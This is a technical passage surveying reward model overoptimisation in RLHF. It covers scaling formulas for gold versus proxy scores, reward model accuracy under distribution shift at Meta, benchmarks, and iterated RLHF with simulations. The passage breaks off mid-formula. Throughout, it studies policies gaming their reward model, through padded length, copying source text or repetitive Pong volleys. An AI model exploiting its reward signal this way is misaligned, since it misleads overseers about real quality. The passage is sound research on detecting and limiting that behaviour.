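In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against a third-generation reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, until its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. One policy was 250 nats from the supervised policy in KL divergence, while the project's final policies were only 14 and 18 nats from it.

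The team's reward models agreed with labelers on 62% of pairs in which both summaries came from policies trained with RLHF. Simpler measures did worse. ROUGE, for example, agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from supervised policies but only about 50% of pairs from RLHF policies, which is no better than guessing.

The reward models scored only 62% partly because the pairs were hard to judge. The researchers themselves agreed on only about 65% of pairs sampled from a single RLHF policy, compared with 73% of pairs from a supervised policy. By the reasoning applied earlier to InstructGPT's labelers, 65% agreement means that a perfect reward model would score between 65% and 77%, so the reward models fell 3 to 15 points short. To isolate the loss due to the policy's movement, one would have to subtract the shortfall on the supervised policy's pairs, where a perfect reward model would score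 higher.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors that most affect a policy. In another test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But when the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The policies trained with RLHF wrote longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the largest policy's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

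### Curves for the rise and fall in quality

Gao and colleagues traced the whole rise and fall with their gold reward model. They optimised responses against the smaller proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N sampling, and recorded the average gold score at each distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the initial policy. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence follows from the number of samples:

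$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The best of 1,000 responses is therefore only 5.9 nats from the initial policy. With the initial policy's average gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. If $b$ were zero, quality would keep rising in proportion to $d$. A positive $b$ makes the curve bend down. Setting the slope to zero gives the position of the peak:

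| | Best-of-N sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score peaks at $d =$ | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score is back to zero at $d =$ | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

According to these formulas, a policy trained by reinforcement learning loses all its gains once its KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak. For best-of-N sampling, the factor is four.

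Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

The previous section's example with normal distributions explains the first coefficient. With a true reward of variance 1 and errors of variance $s^2$, tilting the initial policy towards high scores raises the mean true reward by

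$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}$$

This is $1.41d$ with a perfect reward model and $d$ if the errors vary as much as the quality does. Such errors make the line less steep but keep it straight. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the bend mostly to the reward model's failures on responses outside its training distribution, so $b$ is the coefficient most relevant to distribution shift.

For proxies of different sizes trained on the same amount of data, $a$ could be the same under reinforcement learning, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. Small changes in $b$ have large effects. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.30$, the gold score peaks at 3.1 after 106 nats. If $b$ falls to 0.25, it peaks at 5.0 after 403 nats.

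More comparisons also raised the gold score and narrowed its gap to the proxy score, but less regularly, and Aouad and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of data. Proxies of every size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. With 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

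Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and that the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner, although one might expect it to. The experiments compared only these two sizes.

The optimisation method had a larger effect. Reinforcement learning used many more nats than best-of-N sampling to reach the same proxy score, because some of its changes to the policy are unrelated to reward. The two methods' gold scores were more alike at equal proxy scores than at equal distances. A distance of 10 nats can be extreme for best-of-N sampling but modest for reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot set the same safety limit in nats for both.

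One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what lies behind the averages. The table gives the answer that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest:

| Responses to choose from | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
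| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scores the right answer highest among ten responses, but among a hundred it scores a much worse one highest. The gold model is also wrong to score the pothole above the sponge.

Quality follows a similar rise and fall when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), policies trained directly on a fixed set of comparisons with methods such as DPO, and GPT-4 judged their responses. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic. A rise and fall in quality therefore does not by itself show that an explicit reward model has lost accuracy.

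### Checking one reward model with another

A developer without a gold model can hold back some of the human comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic split its comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. It then trained policies against reward models from the first half and scored the policies' responses with reward models from the second. In one set of runs, it trained policies of several sizes against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model.

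The scores from the reward models trained on each half of the data diverged as policy training went on. Anthropic thought this probably meant that the reward model used for training was less robust and easier to exploit at higher rewards, and had become overconfident about the policy. Suppose that model scores the trained policy's response 3 points above the initial policy's, while the other scores it 2 points above. The first model then predicts that people will prefer the new response 95% of the time, and the second predicts 88%. Without human labels, we can't tell whether even the lower figure is accurate.

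The check catches errors that depend on which comparisons fell in the first half, but it can miss errors that both halves share. If the dataset has no examples of confident claims that nobody can verify, neither reward model learns to score them lower, and both may overrate a policy that makes such claims. Anthropic calls the experiments inconclusive for this reason, and the divergence between the two models' scores probably understates the true error.

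Nie and colleagues ran a similar check on Meta's chat characters, measuring how often their reward models scored each new policy version's responses above the previous version's. For version 12, a reward model trained on conversations with users scored the new responses higher 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day trial with real users, version 12 lowered one measure of engagement by 2.9% and left another almost unchanged. Version 11 had raised the same two measures by 18.2% and 4.5%.

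The team concluded that it had pushed the policy to where the reward model was unreliable. It has since tried to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally at 60%. That limit is a rule of thumb for this product, based on eight public releases, only one of which did badly.

Before the public launch, Meta also had people compare each version with the one before. People preferred the newer version 50.2–52.5% of the time, while the reward model preferred it 53.6–57.6% of the time. Noisy labels alone could produce much of this difference, so it doesn't necessarily mean the reward model was overconfident. Suppose the newer response really is better in 56% of pairs, and each labeler picks the better response three times out of four. Labelers will then prefer the newer version in only 53% of pairs ($0.56\times0.75+0.44\times0.25$).

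### New prompts and new responses

Both prompts and responses can differ from those in a reward model's training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) examined both and found that accuracy falls under distribution shift. It also measured calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, people prefer a response in 73% of the pairs where the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred.

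Unfamiliar prompts had relatively little effect on the reward model's calibration. The model was overconfident, and therefore poorly calibrated, on responses somewhat unlike the training data, but its calibration on responses very unlike the training data was excellent, even better than on familiar ones.

Good calibration doesn't make a reward model useful, however. One that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for each pair and is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its low confidence would at least alert a developer to the problem, whereas overconfidence would not. A policy that changes gradually will probably write somewhat unfamiliar responses before very unfamiliar ones. Training also favours responses with unusually high scores, so the reward model may stay confident about an optimised policy's responses for longer than about other unfamiliar text.

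Stiennon and colleagues report a more encouraging result for a change in prompts. They trained reward models only on Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which labelers agreed with each other. The smaller model reached 62.4%. Relative to labeler agreement, the larger model lost little accuracy when the source of the text changed.

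### Later batches of comparisons at Meta

Reward models in production face changes in prompts and policies together. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models between September and December 2024, each on all the comparisons available at the time, and tested each of them on four batches. Some comparisons were static, meaning that labelers judged responses to a finished conversation. Others were interactive, with labelers chatting to the character and judging its responses turn by turn. Each cell gives the accuracy on static comparisons first and on interactive ones second:

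| Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | **72.5% / 60.8%** | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| 18 October | 71.5% / 63.4% | **72.1% / 64.4%** | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| 18 November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | **72.5% / 62.8%** | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | **74.2% / 66.9%** |

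The bold figures show accuracy on the newest batch in each reward model's training data. They average 72.8% for static comparisons and 63.7% for interactive ones. On batches collected after training, to the right of the bold figures, the averages are 57.3% and 51.6%, so the reward models did little better than guessing on later interactive comparisons. Nie and colleagues suggest that live conversations shift more or are harder to judge.

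The loss of 12 to 15 points within weeks doesn't follow the pattern that gradual movement of the policy should produce. The September model drops to 57.2% on static comparisons from October, then stays near that level in November and December, although the policy had more time to change. Almost the whole loss comes with the first batch outside the training data, which suggests that something specific to each batch matters more than how far the policy has moved.

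Several things may have changed between batches besides the policy:

- Prompts came from recent traffic, and the team adjusted the selection for topic, conversation length and difficulty.
- Some of the alternative responses came from a pool of policies and others from a model that rewrote responses, so a batch was not simply a sample from the latest policy.
- The team says it kept its labeling guidelines consistent, with minimal adjustments. But it also reports changing them after version 12 used too many emojis, and the questions to labelers changed as features such as image generation arrived.
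- Later pairs may have been closer in quality.

The bold figures could be too high. Nie and colleagues say they kept the conversations used to measure policies' win rates separate from the training conversations, but they don't describe a similar separation when they present these accuracies. If the test pairs were also in the training data, the reward model could have memorised some of them. Even if the pairs were separate, randomly splitting a batch could put the same characters and labelers, and similar conversations, in both the training and test sets.

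In the label-noise experiment described earlier, the team split the data between training and testing, and its pointwise reward models matched single labels only about 60% of the time, hardly more often than an untrained one. So accuracies of 72–75% on static comparisons would be surprising if the batches had ordinary single labels, but plausible if they had clean labels or easy pairs. On later batches, the older reward models may have been hardly better than an untrained one. This comparison is only rough because the two experiments used different pairs.

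The table shows that reward models lose very little accuracy on old batches when new ones are added to the training data. The December model scored 74.2% on September's static comparisons, slightly more than the September model did. A single set of weights could fit all four batches, so it is unlikely that people's preferences had reversed over the three months.

To isolate the effect of the policy, Meta could have an old and a new policy respond to the same prompts, then ask the same labelers to compare pairs of responses from each policy under the same guidelines. Meta could also report how often the labelers agreed, to show whether one policy's pairs were harder to judge. Any remaining drop in the reward model's accuracy would then come from the responses.

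### Benchmarks and training results

Developers choosing a reward model often consult a benchmark, which tests the model on a fixed set of responses from other policies. High accuracy on the benchmark is useful only if it carries over to the developer's own policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the widely used RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with them.

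*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts and responses written by people or by 20 models. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

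Scores on the new benchmark predict the results of best-of-N sampling well. The team sampled 16 responses to each prompt in several standard tests from the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best response. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it picked was 0.87. But best-of-16 sampling is only about 1.8 nats from the initial policy, so this result applies to responses that the supervised policy produces fairly often.

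The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. The team started from the same policy each time, trained it with PPO against one of 17 reward models, and averaged the resulting policy's scores on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO, which had raised the average from 54.1 to 60.3.

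Despite that plateau, accuracy may still matter once the policy has moved. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint they found across several training settings. If quality rose and then fell, they would have picked a checkpoint near the peak, so a less accurate reward model could look as good as a more accurate one even if its policy later collapsed. The tests also measure abilities such as mathematics and following instructions, so they may not detect when a policy learns to flatter or to pad its answers.

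The reward model's starting point made a larger difference. Training worked much less well when the reward model was built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3, even though both descend from the same pretrained model. Reward models built from Llama Instruct did better on the benchmark, with a top score of 72.8 compared with 68.2 for those built from the supervised Tulu model. Yet high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all when the two had different starting points. Lowering the KL penalty did not eliminate the difference. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts.

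Malik and colleagues describe this as a difference between on-policy and off-policy reward models, but their experiment doesn't establish the cause. A reward model that starts from the policy's own weights may represent the policy's typical responses more accurately. It might also spread its scores more widely over those responses, which speeds up training even if its accuracy is no higher. GPT-4o judged most of the comparisons in their Tulu dataset, so the size of the effect could be different for human preferences. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the finished reward model.

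## Does retraining on comparisons of the current policy's responses help?

Developers use iterated RLHF to correct a reward model's errors on a new policy's responses. It helps in most experiments, but the gains shrink after a few rounds and depend on what the developer keeps from earlier rounds.

### One round of the algorithm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the procedure step by step:

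1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts. In the first round, this is the supervised policy.
2. Labelers mark the better response in each pair.
3. The developer combines the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the combined data. It starts from the same checkpoint in every round, with a new scalar head.
5. The developer chooses a policy to start from and trains it against the reward model, usually with PPO and a KL penalty. This policy writes the responses for the next round.

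If the developer keeps all the comparisons and measures the KL penalty from the supervised policy, round $k$ amounts to

$$\hat r_k = \arg\min_r \sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}(r;D_j), \qquad \pi_k = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r_k(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

where $D_j$ is the set of comparisons of responses from $\pi_{j-1}$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss.

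Developers vary most of these steps. They can train the reward model on only the newest comparisons, or average the reward models from several rounds. They can continue training the latest policy or restart from the supervised one. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to running the procedure with open models, two different policies can write the two responses in a pair, and the developer can begin with an existing dataset.

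### The resemblance to DAgger

DAgger, the remedy for compounding errors in imitation learning, has the same loop. In each round, the policy retrains on the expert's answers for every situation $s$ it has reached so far:

$$\hat\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{s\in D_1\cup\dots\cup D_t} \ell\big(\pi(s),\pi^*(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's choice is from the expert's. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) contrasts this pooling with most reinforcement learning, which fits only fresh data. DAgger can also let the expert act part of the time during data collection. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, on Super Mario Bros. and on handwriting recognition, and it outperformed earlier methods on the two games.

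In iterated RLHF, the reward model is the learner, and the latest policy determines which responses the reward model has to score. Labelers give less information than DAgger's expert because they say only which of two responses is better.

A more important difference is that DAgger's learner reaches new situations through its own actions, whereas a reward model gets its inputs from a second network, the policy, which is trained towards responses the reward model scores highly. Training the policy this way helps expose the reward model's overestimates, but a small change in the reward model can completely change the next round's data.

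The example with three kinds of response shows how much the data can depend on the reward model's scores. At $\beta=0.25$, overrated responses make up 0.9% of the policy's output if the reward model scores them at 1, 32% if it scores them at 2, and 96% if it scores them at 3.

Wolf and colleagues connect this to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the responses of a policy optimised against it would give the same reward model. Repeated retraining provably converges to such a model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the policy's responses change only slightly when the reward model does. PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy, so the researchers don't expect the last condition to hold in general. DAgger's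 success therefore doesn't guarantee that iterated RLHF will converge.

### What the new comparisons contain

The same example shows why comparisons of the current policy's responses can be so useful. Overrated responses, which the reward model scores at 3 although their true reward is −1, grew from 0.1% of the output to 19.8% after training at $\beta=0.5$. Collecting 1,000 comparisons from each policy would give, on average:

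| Kinds of response in the pair | From the reference policy | From the policy at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Overrated and ordinary | 1.8 | 175 |
| Overrated and good | 0.2 | 143 |
| Ordinary and good | 178 | 318 |
| Two of the same kind | 820 | 364 |

The share of pairs that can reveal the error rises from 0.2% to 32%, or from about 2 to about 318 in 1,000 comparisons. The old reward model predicts that people will prefer the overrated response in about 293 of these 318 pairs, but given the true rewards, they would prefer it in about 64.

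With two such comparisons, the score of overrated responses relative to ordinary ones has a standard error of about 1.6, so the data could hardly distinguish a true reward of −1 from one of 1. With 318 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.15. If the retrained reward model scores overrated responses at −1, a policy trained at $\beta=0.5$ reaches a mean true reward of 0.448, compared with 0.161 before. The developer could then lower $\beta$ to 0.25 and reach 0.857, compared with −0.931 under the old reward model at the same $\beta$.

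Waiting until the policy had collapsed to collect the comparisons would be a mistake. At $\beta=0.25$ under the old reward model, 96% of responses are overrated, so most pairs contain two overrated responses, and only about 72 pairs in 1,000 would reveal the error.

Throwing away old comparisons can also bring an error back. Once the reward model scores the overrated responses correctly, the new policy at $\beta=0.5$ produces one only about once in 12,000 responses. The next 1,000 comparisons would include 0.17 of them on average, fewer than in the first round. A reward model trained on those comparisons alone would have almost no evidence against them, and might score them at 3 again.

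New comparisons correct the reward model's errors only on the kinds of responses that the current policy already writes. If the reward model also overrates a kind of response that the policy is very unlikely to write, labelers won't see it in this round. The policy may start writing such responses in a later round, which is one reason to collect comparisons more than once.

### Early experiments

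*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced RLHF in its present form, already collected comparisons throughout training. People compared one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Policy training, labeling and reward model training all ran at the same time, so labelers kept receiving new clips as the policy changed.

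Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons of the current policy's behavior help by training some reward models only on comparisons from the start of training. They labeled the comparisons using the game's true score instead of human judgments. The results were poor. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that people need to give feedback during reinforcement learning and not just before it.

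This is an extreme case of distribution shift. The first clips came from an untrained policy that acted at random, so they had little chance of showing skilful play. A language model starts from a supervised policy that already writes reasonable responses, so the responses in its first comparisons are much closer to those it will later write.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, made the comparison for language at OpenAI, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one condition, labelers judged only the original model's output. In the other, they also judged the current policy's output throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Both conditions used the same total number of human labels, each of which picked the best of four responses. Other labelings then decided which finished policy was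 better:

| Task | Labels | Policy trained with continuing collection preferred | Policy trained with initial collection preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story positively | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continue a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarise Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarise news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changed made almost no difference on the style tasks but a clear difference on summarisation. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data, since language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of labels. If a reward model has already learned the task from its first comparisons, new ones can improve it less.

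The summarisation results are less certain than they look, because training runs vary and the team could not afford to repeat them with human labels. Sampling error is small, since each row is based on 1,024 pairs of outputs. But on Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. If chance differences between runs can make twice the data look worse, they could also account for much of a 64–36 result. The results on the two summarisation tasks do agree, though, and the paper's introduction gives a higher figure of 71% for Reddit posts.

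The labelers who judged the summaries may also have favoured copying over better summarizing. The policies trained with continuing collection mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The team suspects that labelers checked for copying because it was quick. Labelers from the same company supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so a reward model that learned this preference more accurately would have produced a policy that won more often.

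Collecting comparisons throughout training was also difficult. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time the checks caught a careless labeler, some of that person's labels had already been used in training. The team planned to collect comparisons in batches from then on, as Stiennon and colleagues did in the next project.

### Repeated collection at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic collected comparisons repeatedly because its first dataset contained few excellent responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the datasets from best-of-N sampling and from successive RLHF policies had far more responses with high reward model scores than the original dataset. Anthropic expected these responses to help the reward model learn finer distinctions between good responses.

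Crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained with the newer comparisons to models trained on the original dataset alone. But the crowdworkers' ratings during training did not match the reward models' predictions, so the reward models' scores were not a reliable guide to how much the policy had improved.

Meta's policies also improved over the 14 weekly batches described in *Llama 2*, but other things changed too. Later batches were generally larger because Meta hired more labelers, and the labelers became more practised. Meta also deliberately collected conversations with more turns. Its reward models therefore had more data and different data as well as fresher data, and we can't tell from the results how much each contributed. The same is true of Meta's later chat characters, for which retrained reward models recovered their accuracy on each new batch.

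*RLHF Workflow* says both projects showed that repeatedly collecting comparisons can substantially improve a model, but notes that outsiders can't fully access their data, models or training details. Researchers have used formulas and simulations to get a more controlled estimate.

### A formula for several rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to several rounds. In one round, the gold score at distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ is $d(a-b\log d)$, and the $b\log d$ term eventually makes it fall. Now suppose that a developer divides the same distance equally among $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If each round follows the same formula from its own starting point, the total is

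$$R_k(d) = k\times\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,\big(a-b\log d+b\log k\big)$$

At a given distance $d$, $k$ rounds therefore yield a gold score $b\,d\log k$ higher than a single round does. Retraining helps because each reward model only scores responses fairly close to those it was trained on.

The derivation leaves $a$ unchanged, so retraining doesn't reduce the losses from selecting on noisy scores.

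The formula also gives the best total distance for each number of rounds, though Gao and colleagues don't work this out. Setting the slope of $R_k$ to zero gives

$$d_k = k\,e^{a/b-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_k(d_k) = k\,b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

so both the best distance and the best attainable score grow in proportion to $k$. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.30$ from the previous section, this gives:

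| Rounds | Gold score if total distance stays at 10.3 | Best total distance | KL divergence there (nats) | Gold score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 20.6 | 425 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 30.9 | 957 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 41.2 | 1,701 | 12.4 |

If the total distance is fixed, each extra round adds less than the one before. If the policy can go further with each round, every round adds the same 3.1 points. Gao and colleagues scaled their gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a gain of 12.4 points over four rounds would be more than twelve standard deviations. A policy is unlikely to improve that much, which suggests that the assumptions fail well before the fourth round.

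Proportional growth depends on $a$ and $b$ staying the same in every round, because it comes from adding $k$ identical rises. Gao and colleagues' own results give a reason to doubt that $a$ and $b$ are constant. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from the same kind of reward model. A policy that has been through several rounds also starts from a higher score, so it may gain less from the next round. However, a developer who pools comparisons across rounds trains each reward model on more data than the last, which could improve the coefficients.

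The formula also assumes that distances add up across rounds. In the experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty, so $d$ grew steadily. But a new reward model may push the policy in a different direction or reverse some of its earlier changes. The total distance would then be less than the sum of the distances from each round.

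Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. Their single-round formula has an infinite slope at the starting point, so splitting a fixed distance into more and more rounds would raise the predicted score without limit. They did not test their assumptions and left experiments with several rounds to future work.

The cost of labels also limits the number of rounds. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, but in the same paper, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A developer with 20,000 comparisons who trained each reward model only on the newest batch could run about ten rounds before the batches became so small that the reward models were nearly useless. Pooling comparisons across rounds relaxes this limit.

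### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues had proposed. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the labelers and labeled the policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. They trained each policy with PPO for 6,000 steps and a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, so it could move hundreds of nats. They scored responses to 2,000 new prompts during training and ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

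The best method pooled the comparisons from all the rounds and restarted from the supervised policy each time. With every round, the proxy's scores came closer to the gold scores, and the policy reached a higher gold score at a given KL divergence. The improvements shrank in later rounds and had mostly levelled off after the third. Some overoptimisation remained in the fourth round with every method.

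To find out what mattered, the researchers kept the restart from the supervised policy and varied only the training data for the reward model:

- **Newest only:** the 1,000 comparisons from the latest round.
- **Sampled:** a mixture from all rounds, kept at the size of a single round.
- **Pooled:** every comparison so far, which makes 4,000 by the fourth round.

Beyond about 200 nats, gold scores fell below zero for first-round policies but stayed positive for fourth-round policies with all three methods. The reward models trained only on the newest comparisons had no more data than the first-round model, so their improvement must have come from which responses the comparisons covered. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that fresh comparisons help even without more data.

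Pooling did better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, and sampling did slightly better than using only the newest comparisons. Both results fit the earlier calculation, in which discarding old comparisons let a corrected error return. But pooling also gave the reward model four times as much data, and sampling, which kept the amount constant, gained only a little from the older rounds. Most of pooling's advantage may therefore have come from the extra data. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the supervised policy would show how much extra data helps without fresh responses.

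The number of comparisons probably mattered more than usual here. The first reward model was trained on only 1,000, fewer than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed before they began to learn much. Wolf and colleagues went through the comparisons five times, but extra passes had not helped in the earlier work. A developer who starts with 50,000 comparisons has a much better first reward model and may gain less from the second round.

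Combining reward models worked less well than combining data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights of the models from all rounds did not clearly beat using only the latest model. Older reward models weren't trained on the newer comparisons, so averaging brings some of their errors back into the score.

The researchers also checked for problems that don't show up in average scores. They rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance, then measured how much the two distributions differed, using the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the difference grew again once the policy had moved far enough, and it grew fastest in the first round. This measure can miss errors, because a reward model that gave the right set of scores to the wrong responses would show no discrepancy.

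### Why it helps to restart the policy

The choice of starting policy had a large effect. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the supervised policy with continuing from the latest one, using sampled comparisons in both cases. The restarted policies improved every round. The continued ones overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover in the third or fourth, when their average gold score never rose above zero.

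A better reward model may fail to improve such a policy because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. In the example with three kinds of response, training at $\beta=0.1$ against the faulty reward model would leave the policy producing a good response about once in 5 million attempts. If the developer then corrects the reward model and draws a few hundred thousand new samples, they will probably all be the kind that the faulty model overrated. The corrected model gives them all the same low score, so the scores don't indicate how to change the policy. The supervised policy produces a good response about one time in ten, so training that restarts from it can reinforce good responses immediately.

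Real responses vary more than this, but the experiments support the same conclusion. The continued policies had lost entropy, meaning their output had become less varied, and Wolf and colleagues say this is why the policies stopped improving.

The researchers also tried a compromise that averages the weights of the latest policy with those of the policy it started from. This gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most didn't recover, and the method still did worse than restarting. However, restarting discards the previous round's policy training and limits how good the final policy can be.

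This affects how well the simulation tests the formula for several rounds. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, so that gains add up. When the policy restarts, only the improved reward model carries over, and there is no reason to expect a gain proportional to the number of rounds. The continued policies match the formula more closely, and they did worst. But they had also trained past their peak in the first round, and the best result under the formula requires stopping at the peak in every round. Wolf and colleagues therefore stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart the policy.

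### Would larger models give the same result?

The models in this simulation are very small. Meta's reward models for its chat characters have 70 billion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the larger proxy. For Llama 2, Meta collected an average of over 70,000 comparisons in each weekly batch, compared with 1,000 per simulated round.

Wolf and colleagues defend the small policy by pointing out that policy size had little effect on the shape of the overoptimisation curve in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments compared only two sizes, both larger than 410 million parameters, and covered a single round.

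Reward model size clearly affected the simulation's results. When the proxy reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, averaging several models' scores became much more effective, as did training on the lowest of those scores. By the fourth round, both methods did nearly as well as pooling the comparisons. Averaging policy weights also worked better with the larger proxies. Later rounds improved on the first at both sizes, but the ranking of the methods could be different at 70 billion parameters.

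The gold model also makes later rounds easier than they would be with human labelers, because it separates two nearly equal responses as consistently as two very different ones. Meta found that human labelers become less certain as responses improve, so a thousand human comparisons may improve the reward model less in the fourth round than in the first. Gains could therefore flatten sooner with human labelers than in the simulation.

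No direct replication with larger models seems to have appeared. The closest later work is mainly theoretical. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining can fail because a policy can exploit a reward model's errors and then produce training data that reinforces them. In their small-scale experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

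Retraining can fail when the reward model has too little capacity, as happens with the earlier model that scored summaries only by length. After training on comparisons of short summaries, it gave longer ones higher scores, so the policy overshot the ideal length. Retraining it only on comparisons of the overlong summaries reverses the scoring, and the policy then makes its summaries too short. Training on equal numbers of both comparisons gives a slope of zero, so every summary gets the same score. More rounds don't help, because the model can't give its highest score to a length in the middle.

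Gauthier and colleagues trace the general problem to something that ordinary iterated RLHF leaves out. A response that the policy writes now also affects the next reward model, because it becomes training data. They show that a policy which took this into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \bar g\cdot I(x,y)$$

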